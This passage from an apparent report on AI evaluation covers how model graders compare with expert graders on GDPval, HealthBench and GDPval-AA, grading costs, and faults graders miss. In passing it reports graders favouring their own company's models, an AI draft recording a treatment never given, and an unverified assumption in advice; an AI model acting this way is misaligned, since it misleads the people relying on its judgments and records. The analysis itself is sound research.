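Model graders can also be sensitive to the order of the two deliverables. *Superintelligent judges*, from the assessment firm No More Marking, reports that a model grader tended to prefer the second of two pieces of student writing. Human judges barely have this problem. Of the more than 37 million human decisions in the firm's database, 51% favoured the piece on the left. Random ordering stops the bias from helping any particular model, but it doesn't improve the individual verdicts.

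### Why matching the experts is not enough

GDPval's grader agrees with experts in 65.7% of comparisons, while experts agree with each other in 70.8%. This gap of about five percentage points looks small partly because the experts' own agreement is low. Suppose that every comparison has a verdict most experts would give, that there are no ties, and that each expert independently gives the majority verdict with the same probability. To agree with each other 70.8% of the time, experts would each have to give the majority verdict about 82% of the time. The grader would give it only about 74% of the time. It would therefore depart from the majority in about 26% of comparisons, against 18% for an expert, or nearly 50% more often.

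GDPval also relies on three experts for each deliverable. Under the same assumptions, the majority of any three experts would be right 92% of the time. Running the model grader three times would help much less, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. A grader that agreed with experts 70.8% of the time, as often as they agree with one another, would therefore be only as good as one expert working alone. A perfect grader would agree with individual experts 82% of the time.

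The score a model grader needs to match experts also varies between benchmarks. GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 is towards the top of the range for HealthBench's physicians. On ClinConsensus, where two groups of physicians averaged 0.772 when compared with each other, the same score would be near the bottom of the physicians' range. Developers can therefore most easily claim that a model grader has reached "expert level" on tasks where experts are least consistent.

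Agreement rates also conceal the direction of a grader's mistakes. Suppose a physician marks 100 criteria and finds that 77 are met. Three model graders each agree with the physician on 78 of the 100:

| Model grader | Criteria it marks as met | Agreement with the physician | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs equally in both directions | 77 | 78% | 0.69 |
| Errs only by being too strict | 55 | 78% | 0.75 |
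| Errs only by being too lenient | 99 | 78% | 0.48 |

The strict grader has the best macro F1, so choosing by that measure would select it, even though it finds that the model met 55% of the criteria and the physician found 77%. The even-handed grader makes just as many mistakes, but its total matches the physician's exactly.

If a grader is equally strict with every model, the ranking doesn't change, but a grader may be strict about a habit that only some models have. Physicians differ over whether to give credit for advice that a reply only implies, so their verdicts partly balance out. A model grader that always refuses this credit will consistently penalise the models that tend to imply advice.

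### Agreement among model graders

Measuring how often model graders agree with one another requires no paid experts, so developers may be tempted to use agreement as a test of quality. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, criticises the emphasis on consistency. Most research on these graders has tested whether their verdicts stay the same when repeated or when the prompt changes slightly, and much less has tested whether the verdicts are valid.

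Most research on these graders has tested whether their verdicts stay the same when the grading is repeated or the prompt changes slightly, and much less has tested whether the verdicts are valid.

Han and Kim set out to discover whether more agreement among model graders brings them closer to people. A common theory is that graders disagree where the rubric is unclear, so a developer could find the disputed clauses, reword them and get a better rubric without collecting any new human verdicts. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests before the evaluation began, in their own version-controlled files and not in an outside registry. They then followed these steps:

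- Five model graders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google marked a development set, clause by clause.
- The researchers ranked the clauses by how often pairs of graders gave different verdicts.
- Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the most disputed clauses, using the cases that had divided the graders and the reasons they gave.
- As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of randomly chosen clauses from the rest of the rubric.
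- The five graders marked new cases with each version, and the researchers compared the results with human verdicts that had played no part in the rewriting.

They did this for news summaries, HealthBench replies and chat dialogues. The table shows the change from the original rubric to the rewritten one. It gives agreement among graders as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and works for more than two graders. Agreement with people is measured differently for each kind of text, so those figures can't be compared across the three.

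| Material | Change in agreement among graders | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench replies | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| Chat dialogues | +0.027 | +0.005 |

Only the first gain in agreement among graders was large enough to meet the researchers' criterion for an effect. Rewriting random clauses produced almost none of that gain, so it mattered that the disputed clauses were chosen. But the graders agreed no more than before with the experts who had rated the summaries. On HealthBench the rewriting had no benefit, and agreement with physicians may have fallen slightly, though that result was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

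For example, suppose graders disagree about whether a reply "is suitably cautious", and an editor changes the criterion to "advises the user to see a doctor". The graders will then agree with each other almost every time, but a physician who thinks that sending everyone with a cold to a doctor is bad advice will agree with them less than before.

The experiment tested only one way of rewriting, with an AI model as the editor, and someone who knows the criterion's purpose might do better. None of the five HealthBench clauses the model rewrote had worked examples, because the development set had no suitable ones. The result therefore leaves open whether a rubric can be repaired, but it shows that agreement among graders doesn't prove a repair worked.

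Other research from 2026 points in the same direction. Han and Kim cite Mukherjee and colleagues, who showed that model graders can agree with one another as much as people agree with one another, yet agree much less with people. They also cite Song and colleagues, who argue that model graders can agree because they rely on the same superficial features. A method called CalibratedRubric had more encouraging results. It drops the criteria on which model graders disagree instead of rewriting them, which raised agreement with human verdicts on a benchmark called JudgmentBench. Dropping a criterion removes a source of noise and avoids the change in meaning that rewriting can introduce, but it could also remove something that experts care about and models grade poorly.

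A panel of model graders helps less when its members make the same mistakes. If five graders are each wrong 25% of the time, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 25% of the time when their mistakes are identical. In Han and Kim's experiment, three Claude models agreed with one another more than three small models from different companies did. The two groups also differed in model size, so the company may not be the cause, but a panel drawn from one company probably won't provide independent opinions.

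### Turning verdicts into Elo ratings

GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval, uses a model grader to rank models. It gives every model the same tools and the 220 tasks in GDPval's gold subset. The grader compares two models' deliverables for the same task, whereas OpenAI's experts compare a model's deliverable with a professional's.

The firm converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one model should beat the other, with a tie counting as half a win:

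expected score of A against B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. A computer finds the set of ratings that makes the observed verdicts most probable. This lets the firm rank models that have never been compared directly, using their results against shared opponents. The predictions depend only on differences between ratings, so one rating, called the anchor, must be fixed and the others measured from it.

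A single Google model did all the grading in the first version of GDPval-AA. In April 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI at work, wrote that the benchmark "tells us nothing" and "needs to stop being reported" because one AI model was grading all the others and the tasks were public (quoted in gentic.news, *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'*, 2026). The grader may favor certain kinds of answers, and companies can train their models on public tasks. The second problem would apply equally if experts did the grading.

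The first part can be checked because experts have compared some of the same models with professionals. The systems-analysis.ru wiki article *GDPval-AA v2* lists the ratings on the original scale as of 1 July 2026. The table shows them beside OpenAI's results from expert graders.

| Model | Wins or ties, expert graders | GDPval-AA rating, original scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 1769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 1674 |
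| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 1753 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | Outside the top 12 (below 1620) |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1294 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 348 |

The AI grader and the human experts ranked the six models in nearly the same order. The only clear difference is that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 swap places, and the experts had put them less than three points apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with a Google grader than with human experts, which is some evidence against strong self-preference. The grader's scores are therefore somewhat informative. But six models that range from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 are easy to rank, and the tools and settings differed between the two tests. The comparison doesn't show much about whether the grader can separate two models of similar quality, which is what most readers of a leaderboard want to know.

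### The panel and the human anchor

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the single grader with a rotating panel of models from several companies. It also raised models' step limit from 100 to 250 and set human performance at 1000 on the Elo scale. Claude Fable 5 came first with 1818, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 1638 and GPT-5.5 with 1531.

The gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 was almost unchanged under the new graders. Artificial Analysis had rated Claude at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769 under the old system, according to an archived leaderboard from 3 June. That 121-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 67% for Claude, and the later 107-point lead corresponds to 65%. Two models are a small sample, but the result suggests that Claude's lead did not depend on one grader's preferences.

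In the current version, Artificial Analysis picks one model from a panel of three (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5) to grade each comparison, rather than having all three vote. Gemini grades every task with audio or video. The panel therefore makes each verdict no more reliable than before, but it keeps any one company's model from deciding all of them.

Using a panel of graders reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. Suppose two models are equally good, but a grader prefers the one from its own company 60% of the time. If that grader gives all the verdicts, the favoured model leads by about 70 Elo points. If it gives a third of them and the other graders are neutral, the favoured model wins 53% of the time and leads by about 23 points. When both models' makers have a grader on the panel, the two biases roughly cancel out, but a model whose maker has no grader there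 remains at a disadvantage against one whose maker does.

Any such disadvantage hasn't kept Meta and Moonshot, which have no grader on the panel, from ranking near the top. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the current leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points either way, so the order of the three is uncertain, and a hidden bias of 23 points would be enough to change it. Artificial Analysis checked a different panel, used for Harvey LAB-AA, for self-preference and reports "minimal bias", but gives no figure.

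According to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026), Mollick still objected to the June version's use of AI models to grade other models on public questions, and he thought it unclear how the firm had established the human rating.

His second point is a good one. With human professionals set at 1000, GPT-5.5's rating of 1531 predicts a score of about 96% against them. OpenAI's experts gave it 84.9%, with each tie counted as a full win. Counting ties as half, as Elo does, would lower that to between 74% and 83%, depending on how many comparisons were ties. That range corresponds to a rating of roughly 1185 to 1280, about 250 to 350 points below the rating from the model graders.

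Several things could explain the gap. Model graders may rate AI work higher than experts do, perhaps because it shares their style. Experts may mark down work they recognise as AI-generated, in which case the model graders could be more accurate. GPT-5.5 may also have done better work with Artificial Analysis' tools than with OpenAI's. And if the professionals' deliverables were seldom compared directly with the strongest models' work, the ratings would depend on a chain of other comparisons, in which small errors add up. Without published head-to-head results between models and professionals, nobody can say which explanation is right, and although the ranking may be sound, the claim about humans is much weaker.

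Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the scale's human anchor in September to keep ratings stable as it added models. Version 2.1 instead fixes an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. A rating of 1866 now shows only how a model compares with other models, not with professionals. The firm has also dropped GDPval-AA from its main index, where it had carried more weight than any other test in June.

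Version 2.1 also allows for unreliable graders, using a method called Crowd-BT. In its standard form, the method assumes that a grader sometimes gives the opposite of the right verdict. Suppose A should beat B 76% of the time, which corresponds to an Elo lead of 200 points. If the grader is right 90% of the time, A will win 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.24, or 71%, of the verdicts. An ordinary Elo calculation would turn that into a lead of about 154 points, but Crowd-BT recovers the full 200 because it attributes some of A's losses to grader error. However, Artificial Analysis estimates the graders' quality from past GDPval-AA verdicts, which also came from model graders, so the method can correct for random mistakes but not for a preference that all the graders share.

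### The best case for model graders

A model grader can apply one standard to a large amount of work. Han and Kim collected almost 130,000 verdicts in less than 24 hours. GDPval's experts need more than an hour for each comparison, so the 1,980 comparisons for one model take around 2,000 hours. At that pace, few organisations could have experts compare every new model, repeat the test with different settings, or regrade old work after finding a fault in the method.

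Some model graders are also very consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly identical verdicts when Han and Kim ran it repeatedly with its randomness turned off. GPT-6 Luna was less consistent, and disagreement among its repeated verdicts on news summaries reached 0.246, where zero means no disagreement. A developer can measure a model's consistency in an afternoon, but nobody has yet tested how often HealthBench's physicians would repeat their own verdicts.

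Rankings also tend to stay similar when the grader changes. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the model graders on three other tests. Most models moved by less than a point on its overall index, and the same models stayed at the top. The largest change was 2.7 points, which could reorder models with close scores. Those tests have reference answers, so grading them takes less judgment than grading a legal memo. Still, together with the GDPval-AA results, this is good evidence that model graders can tell strong models from weak ones.

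A company comparing drafts of its own model may need only a grader whose error is consistent. A model grader that scores ten points too high every night can still catch a fall in quality overnight. The error becomes a problem when the company publishes the score as a comparison with a competitor or with human professionals.

### What a validation study has to report

Before a model grader replaces experts, a study should have the model and several experts judge each of a set of new deliverables. It should report how often the grader matches the experts' majority verdict and how often a single expert matches the majority of the others. The single expert's rate is a fair standard for the grader, unlike the rate at which two experts agree with each other.

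The most important result is the difference between the grader's average score and the experts' average score for each model tested. If the grader scores every model five points too high, a developer can subtract five points. If it scores GPT models seven points too high and Claude models three points too high, comparing them requires a separate correction for each company. A single agreement rate across all models would not distinguish these cases.

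Finding a bias of that size takes a lot of expert work. GDPval's grader and experts disagree in about a third of comparisons. At that rate, measuring one model's bias to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes more than 500 comparisons, even if all of them are independent. A study with 50 comparisons per model would have a margin of error of about 16 points and could miss a bias large enough to reverse the rankings on most leaderboards.

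Researchers also need to publish how they treated awkward cases. In a checklist that Han and Kim follow, Rao and Callison-Burch ask researchers to state the scale, how they handled ties and missing verdicts, and whether they calculated agreement for single items or averages. Researchers should also list any tasks the grader could not mark, as OpenAI did for GDPval. They should swap the order of pairs and give the grader padded deliverables, as they would to test experts for a shared bias.

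Researchers should test separately whether the grader ranks models in the same order as experts do. The test should include several models that experts find hard to separate, because models of very different quality are too easy to rank. Researchers should report how often the grader puts a pair in the experts' order. They should also report which pairs the experts themselves couldn't order with confidence, since disagreement on those pairs doesn't show that the grader is wrong.

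A grader's validation also goes out of date as the models it grades change. OpenAI checked GPT-4.1 against physicians on replies that models wrote in 2025 or earlier, and Artificial Analysis still uses it to grade HealthBench replies from the models of late 2026. Those replies may have fewer obvious errors and more borderline ones, which physicians disagree about most often. Justifying the use of GPT-4.1 to grade new models requires having physicians grade a sample of the new replies and comparing its grades with theirs.

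## What expert grading costs

Having experts grade every new generation of models would settle many doubts about model graders, but it is expensive. The cost depends on how much of the experts' work a benchmark can reuse.

### One-off and recurring costs

Experts may write the tasks for a benchmark of professional work, make deliverables for comparison, write rubrics and grade the models' work. Only the grading has to be repeated for each new model. The table compares GDPval with LexRubric, the benchmark of Chinese legal work.

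| Job | GDPval | LexRubric | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking tasks | Five reviews per task on average | Experts select or write each question | Once |
| Professional's deliverable or reference answer | About $361 per task | About $177 per question, including the rubric | Once |
| Rubric | One expert writes it, another reviews it | Included above | Once |
| Grading | About $86 per comparison | About $1.50 per question per expert | For every new model |

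Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the $361 by multiplying the time a professional needs for a task, 404 minutes on average, by the median wage in the occupation. At $361 each, the 220 deliverables in the gold subset represent about $79,000 of work.

*LexRubric* reports actual payments. Three legal experts worked on each of 872 questions, and each expert earned between $44.10 and $73.50 per question, for a total of about $154,000. Only 649 questions are in the finished benchmark, so each of those cost about $237.

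Grading was far cheaper, at about $221 for three experts to score answers to 50 questions, or about $1.50 per expert per question. Each question had answers from six models, so if the fee covered all six, an expert earned about 25 cents per answer. Either rate is suspiciously low. OpenAI paid its GDPval experts at least $40 an hour, and at that rate $1.50 pays for just over two minutes of work. In that time, the expert would have to check an average of 19 criteria for each answer.

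Rubric grading should cost less than GDPval's comparisons. A LexRubric expert reads a text answer and decides whether it makes certain points, while a GDPval expert may have to open a dozen reference files and trace an error through a spreadsheet.

### GDPval's bill for one model

Patwardhan and colleagues report an average of 109 minutes and $86 per review. At that rate, the 1,980 comparisons for one model take about 3,600 hours, nearly two years of full-time work for one person, and cost about $170,000. Grading the seven models in the 2025 study would have cost about $1.2 million.

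These totals are rough. The 109 minutes is the time a grader took on first seeing a task. A second comparison on the same task should go faster because the grader already knows the request and the files. The average comparison took more than an hour. At exactly an hour each, the grading would take 1,980 hours and cost about $94,000.

The price per hour is probably too low, however. The $86 is based on median wages of about $47 an hour, and OpenAI recruited people with far more experience than the median worker. At $100 an hour, the total would be between $198,000 and $360,000, not including recruitment, training or quality control.

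*EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on decisions that European executives face, points out that an organisation gradually loses access to the experts who did the original grading. This makes new models harder to grade later, even when there is money to pay for it. New experts would give somewhat different scores, so adding a model eventually means repeating the whole study. It might be cheaper to have the new experts regrade some of the old models' work, which would show how much stricter or more lenient they are than the original graders. At GDPval's prices, 200 such comparisons would cost about $17,000.

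### More tasks or more graders

Suppose a benchmark has T tasks and k experts grade a model's work on each one. The model's average score has this variance, the square of its standard error:

variance = (B + W ÷ k) ÷ T

B is the variance between tasks, which is large if the model does well on some and badly on others. W is the variance between experts' verdicts on the same task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the formula for a model that answers each question k times, but it also applies to k independent graders.

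Adding graders reduces only W, while adding tasks reduces the whole variance. In Miller's example, each verdict is a pass or a fail, and the model's chance of passing a task is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. This makes B 1/12 and W 1/6, which implies a correlation of 0.33 between two graders' verdicts, not far from the chance-corrected agreement of about 0.40 estimated for GDPval. The table uses these values of B and W to divide up 1,980 verdicts.

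| Tasks | Verdicts per task | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,980 | 1 | 2.2 points |
| 660 | 3 | 2.8 points |
| 220 | 9 | 4.2 points |

GDPval uses the last of these arrangements, though its nine verdicts cover three attempts by the model. Even with unlimited verdicts on its 220 tasks, the margin would be 3.8 points. OpenAI already has 1,320 tasks in the full set, and a single verdict on each would give a margin of 2.7 points for about $114,000. But at least some tasks need a second grader to measure how far experts agree.

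New tasks also cost money. If the aim is the most precise average for a given budget, the best number of graders per task is

k = √((W ÷ B) × (cost of creating a task ÷ cost of one more grader on it))

With Miller's variances and GDPval's prices of $361 per task and $86 per comparison, k is 2.9 if the benchmark will test one model. If it will test seven, each additional grader per task adds seven comparisons, which cost $602, and k falls to 1.1. With LexRubric's prices, k would be about 15, because a question costs $177 to prepare and an expert apparently grades six models' answers to it for $1.50. Three graders per task can therefore be sensible for a single study, but a benchmark that will test many models should usually have more tasks and fewer graders.

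Other research mostly supports spending on more tasks rather than more ratings per task. *Don't Label Twice* proves that when choosing the better of two programs that sort items into two categories, it is best to label as many items as possible, once each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable when one person rated each document than when two people rated each of half as many documents.

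Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, reached a different conclusion. They simulated comparisons between models using data in which members of the public had judged, for example, whether a comment was toxic. The smallest set of ratings that gave reliable results almost always had more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports cases where 100 ratings per item worked better than fewer.

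These results conflict less than they seem to. Pandita and colleagues found that extra raters help most with measures that compare the whole spread of opinion, such as whether a model predicts that 60% of people will find a comment offensive. A single rating gives almost no information about that spread. Reporting that seven of ten psychiatrists would accept a reply therefore requires ten psychiatrists per reply, but if a benchmark reports only an average score, it is better to grade more replies than to add raters to each one.

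Testing two models on the same tasks also saves money. The models tend to do badly on the same tasks, so part of the luck in choosing tasks cancels out when a researcher subtracts one score from the other. By Miller's formula, if the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, using the same tasks halves the variance of the difference. With separate sets of tasks, a researcher would need twice as many tasks per model to get the same precision.

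### Correcting a model grader with a few expert verdicts

A model grader can mark thousands of deliverables cheaply but may be too lenient or too strict. Experts can measure that error on a small sample and subtract it from the model grader's average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method:

corrected score = model grader's average on the large set − (model grader's average on the expert sample − experts' average on the same sample)

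Suppose a model grader passes 70% of 2,000 deliverables. Experts grade another 200, drawn at random from the same source, and pass 62% of them. The model grader passes 72% of those 200, 10 points more than the experts did, so the corrected score is 70 − 10 = 60%. This is lower than the experts' 62% because the 200 seem to have been slightly better than the 2,000.

The margin of error for the corrected score is

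1.96 × √(variance of the grader's errors ÷ n + variance of the grader's verdicts ÷ N)

where n is 200 and N is 2,000. Say the model grader wrongly passes 28 of the 200 deliverables and wrongly fails 8. The margin is then 6.1 points, compared with 6.7 for the experts' verdicts alone. That is a small reward for 2,000 extra verdicts, even though the grader agreed with the experts 82% of the time.

With a poor grader, the correction can even widen the margin, because its errors vary more than the experts' verdicts do. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the model grader a weight, λ:

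corrected score = experts' average + λ × (grader's average on the large set − grader's average on the expert sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the model grader. The best weight in the example is about 0.6, which gives a score of 60.8% with a margin of 5.5 points. Experts working alone would have to grade about 300 deliverables to get the same margin.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied the method to six sets of machine translations to find which of two systems translates better. When automatic scores are plentiful, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and automatic scores for the difference between the two systems. A correlation of 0.63 means about 40% fewer human ratings. Gao and colleagues warn that the usual margin of error can be unreliable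 in small samples, and offer an alternative test that assumes symmetry instead of relying on the usual approximation.

The saving depends on the squared correlation, so it would be small for GDPval. The chance-corrected agreement between GDPval's model grader and experts was only about 0.30. If the correlation is close to that, the method would save about 9% of the expert verdicts, or $15,000 of the $170,000 per model. Without the weight, the method would do worse than using expert verdicts alone. On LexRubric, where kappa was 0.59, the saving would be about 35%, but expert verdicts there already cost very little.

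A better model grader would save more expert labels, but only up to a limit. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a grader is no more accurate at judging than the tested model is at the task, no correction of this kind can save more than half of the expert labels. In the paper's tests on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the saving stayed below half for every model. The limit doesn't apply where judging is much easier than doing the work, as it may be for a rubric criterion such as whether a contract names the right court.

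High agreement with experts doesn't guarantee a saving, because a grader that passes everything can agree with them most of the time without identifying any bad deliverables.

The method requires experts to grade a representative sample of the large set, so a developer can't send them only the doubtful cases and apply the formula unchanged. The developer also can't tune the grader on the same expert verdicts used to measure its error, because the grader would then look more accurate than it is. Each new model needs its own expert sample, since a grader may score one company's models too high and another's too low. Even when these conditions are met, the method only estimates the verdicts experts would have given, including any bias they share.

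A developer may be able to get most of the benefit without a correction formula. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) recommends sorting the deliverables into bands by the model grader's score and having people grade a random sample from each band. With 2,000 deliverables in ten equal bands, experts could grade 20 from each, and the average of their grades would be the benchmark score. This prevents the sample from containing, by chance, too many deliverables that the model grader scored highly.

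Liu and colleagues tested this on three sets of human preferences between chatbot answers and on 19 question-answering systems. Once they had used ten bands, the best simple correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main tests. Taking more labels from some bands than others sometimes helped more, but it made the estimates worse when the automatic scores suggested little uncertainty and people's verdicts varied. More accurate scores for each system didn't always make it easier to pick the best one, so a developer who mainly wants a ranking should test how well the sampling plan ranks systems.

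### Review as a cost of using AI at work

The 109 minutes a GDPval expert spends on a deliverable also gives some idea of what it costs to use AI at work, because somebody has to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who asks a model for the deliverable, reviews it, and does the whole task personally if it isn't good enough. They call this "try 1 time, then fix it":

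expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's working time, R is the review time, H is the time the professional needs without AI, and w is the chance that the model's work is good enough. They use the model's GDPval win rate for w, and the figures evidently include ties. For GPT-5 in 2025, the speed-up was

404 ÷ (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 1.12

GPT-5 produced a deliverable about 90 times as fast as a professional, but a professional who used GPT-5 and then reviewed and reworked its output was only 1.12 times as fast as one working without it.

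| Model | Win rate used | Speed-up, ignoring review | Speed-up, try once then fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-4o would have slowed the professional down. A model that works as fast as GPT-5 has to succeed at least 28% of the time to save more time than the review takes. When the same calculation used wages and the model's fees, a professional working alone cost 1.18 times as much as using GPT-5 with review, and 474 times as much as using GPT-5 if nobody checked its work.

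Win rates have since risen a lot. GPT-5.5's rate of 84.9% would give a speed-up of 2.3 times if the other times stayed the same, and review would take up more than 60% of the remaining time. Even a model that always succeeded would give a speed-up of only 3.6 times, so further gains would have to come mostly from faster checking. Halving the review time would raise GPT-5.5's speed-up to about 3.4 times, nearly as much as a perfect model would.

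Patwardhan and colleagues also calculate the speed-up when the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. GPT-5's rises to 1.39 times, while GPT-4o's falls to 0.46 because each failure requires another review. This assumes every attempt has the same chance of success. A professional who explains what went wrong may get a better second attempt, but a model that fails a task once is also more likely to be unable to do it.

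The formula is too pessimistic in some ways. Much of the work that lost to an expert's deliverable was still usable, and a professional can repair a flawed draft instead of starting again. GDPval's graders also had to learn an unfamiliar task and compare two deliverables, whereas someone checking work on their own project already knows the background and has only one deliverable to read.

The published calculation is too optimistic in other respects. It multiplies the average failure rate by the average task length, but models failed more often on long tasks, which take the most time to redo. Suppose half the tasks take 100 minutes and GPT-5 succeeds on 50% of them, while the other half take 708 minutes and it succeeds on 28%. The averages are still 39% and 404 minutes, but the speed-up falls from 1.12 to 1.03. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to write a clear request and the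 consequences of any serious error the reviewer misses.

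## What a grader cannot see in finished work

A lawyer grades a contract before anyone has disputed it, and a physician grades medical advice before the patient has acted on it, so both are partly predicting how the work will turn out. They can find some faults by reading, but others stay hidden until somebody redoes the work or something goes wrong.

### How faults come to light

An expert can find some faults just by reading the work, such as a slide with its last line cut off or a legal letter that names the wrong party.

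Other faults show up only when someone checks the work against its sources or redoes part of it. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, includes a case about a company that services industrial silos. The company thinks it operates only in Alabama, but the log of where it sent its crews lists jobs in five states, so it may owe tax in the other four. A tax return for Alabama alone could be tidy, consistent and correctly added up, and a grader who didn't open the log would have no reason to object.

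Medical notes can have the same problem. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. A reader who doesn't know what happened to the patient would see nothing wrong with the sentence. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced left it in.

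Published reference answers can contain such faults too. *Finance AI benchmarks are misleading*, a post by a blogger called The Agentic Analyst, reports problems in 12% of the public questions in BigFinanceBench. In one reference answer, a fund's managers received more than the fund had earned. The 12% figure is one person's count, but anyone can check an error like that by redoing the sum.

Some faults in a piece of work appear only when people use it. Suppose a lease ties yearly rent increases to a price index but names no substitute, and lawyers on both sides approve it. Years later the statistics office stops publishing the index, and the landlord and tenant end up in court. Similarly, a reply to a patient might correctly list the symptoms that need urgent care, but the patient might stop reading after a reassuring first line.

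Whether a fault is noticed also depends on who is grading. In another of Surge AI's cases, a client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. Owners who have lived in a home for two of the five years before a sale can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax. Anna would qualify on either date, but she stops qualifying around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the exclusion if the sale is delayed for long. OpenAI's Astra did not mention the deadline in any of five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus mentioned it every time.

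A grader who works through the dates will notice that the deadline is missing, but one who only checks the answer to Anna's question will not. In that case, nobody may notice unless the sale falls through and Anna has to start again. Surge AI sells expert-made training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in cases where models lack professional judgement. Also, five attempts at one case don't show which model gives better tax advice.

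Surge AI's rubric catches the omission because a tax expert thought of the deadline in advance. Even so, a deliverable passes if it meets 95% of the criteria. If the criteria count equally, it could miss two out of 40, including the deadline, and still pass.

### What GDPval's graders noticed

GDPval's graders have the reference files but not enough time to redo the work. They spend an average of 109 minutes reviewing two deliverables, while a professional takes an average of 404 minutes to complete a task, so graders can only spot-check the work.

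Patwardhan and colleagues conclude that factual errors are relatively rare, at 2.2% of GPT-5's deliverables compared with 5.1% for broken formatting. But these counts come from graders' written reasons, so they include only the errors that graders noticed and thought worth mentioning. A grader can see overlapping text on a slide in a second, but may need half an hour to find a wrong growth rate in a spreadsheet. Graders would therefore report formatting faults more often even if both kinds of error were equally common.

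The prompt that raised GPT-5's win rate by five points is further evidence that presentation matters. The published version, which omits some details, requires five checks before the model submits its work. Three concern how the pages look, one compares the deliverable with the instructions, and one confirms that the right files are there and open properly. None requires the model to recalculate a figure or compare a claim with the reference files.

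Graders can reasonably prefer neat work, since clients prefer it too. Neatness also used to be evidence that the rest of the work was careful. An accountant who aligned every column had probably checked the totals as well. A model can align the columns because it was prompted to, without taking any more care over the totals, so an expert who trusts tidy work may now trust it too much.

Patwardhan and colleagues did look into how bad GPT-5's failures were. They took deliverables that had lost to the professional's and asked other experts from the same occupation to put them into one of four categories:

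| Rating | Meaning | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud | About 3% |
| Bad | Not fit for use, but not dangerous or offensive | About 26% |
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, but weaker than the professional's | About 48% |
| Model better | The expert disagreed with the original grader | About 23% |

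GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. If the rated losses are typical of all its losses, about 18% of its deliverables were bad or catastrophic, and 1.8% were catastrophic.

Nobody made the same check on the deliverables that won or tied. A clear, persuasive legal memo can win even if it relies on a repealed statute, as long as the grader doesn't look the statute up. This gap matters more as models improve. Wins and ties rose from 39% of comparisons for GPT-5 to 85% for GPT-5.5, so checking only the losses would now leave out most of the model's work.

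The experts didn't rate the professionals' deliverables either, so we don't know whether 1.8% is worse than the human rate. They too were judging finished work, so their ratings can't include disasters that nobody would foresee from reading it.

### Requests that leave things out

Anna hadn't asked about the most important fact in her case. GDPval's requests tend to be more complete than hers. Experts rated 89% of the tasks in the gold subset as well specified and 8% as underspecified.

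Patwardhan and colleagues tested vaguer requests by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The short versions left out details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders found GPT-5's work worse with these prompts, and the model had particular trouble working out the context.

The researchers ran this test on an earlier version of the gold subset, so its win rates aren't comparable with the headline ones. They also don't report having professionals attempt the short versions. People would probably also do worse on them, though at work they could ask a colleague what the client meant. Still, the experiment shows that GPT-5's headline score depended partly on requests that spelled out some of what it would otherwise have had to work out.

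Vague requests also make grading harder, because a wrong assumption can look like a reasonable guess. Surge AI describes a separating couple who asked how to divide their retirement accounts. Claude Opus 5.5 told them they weren't legally married, which Surge AI calls an unverified assumption, and recommended keeping the accounts separate. If they are married, the advice could be sensible in every other respect and still be useless to them.

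### Code that passes its tests

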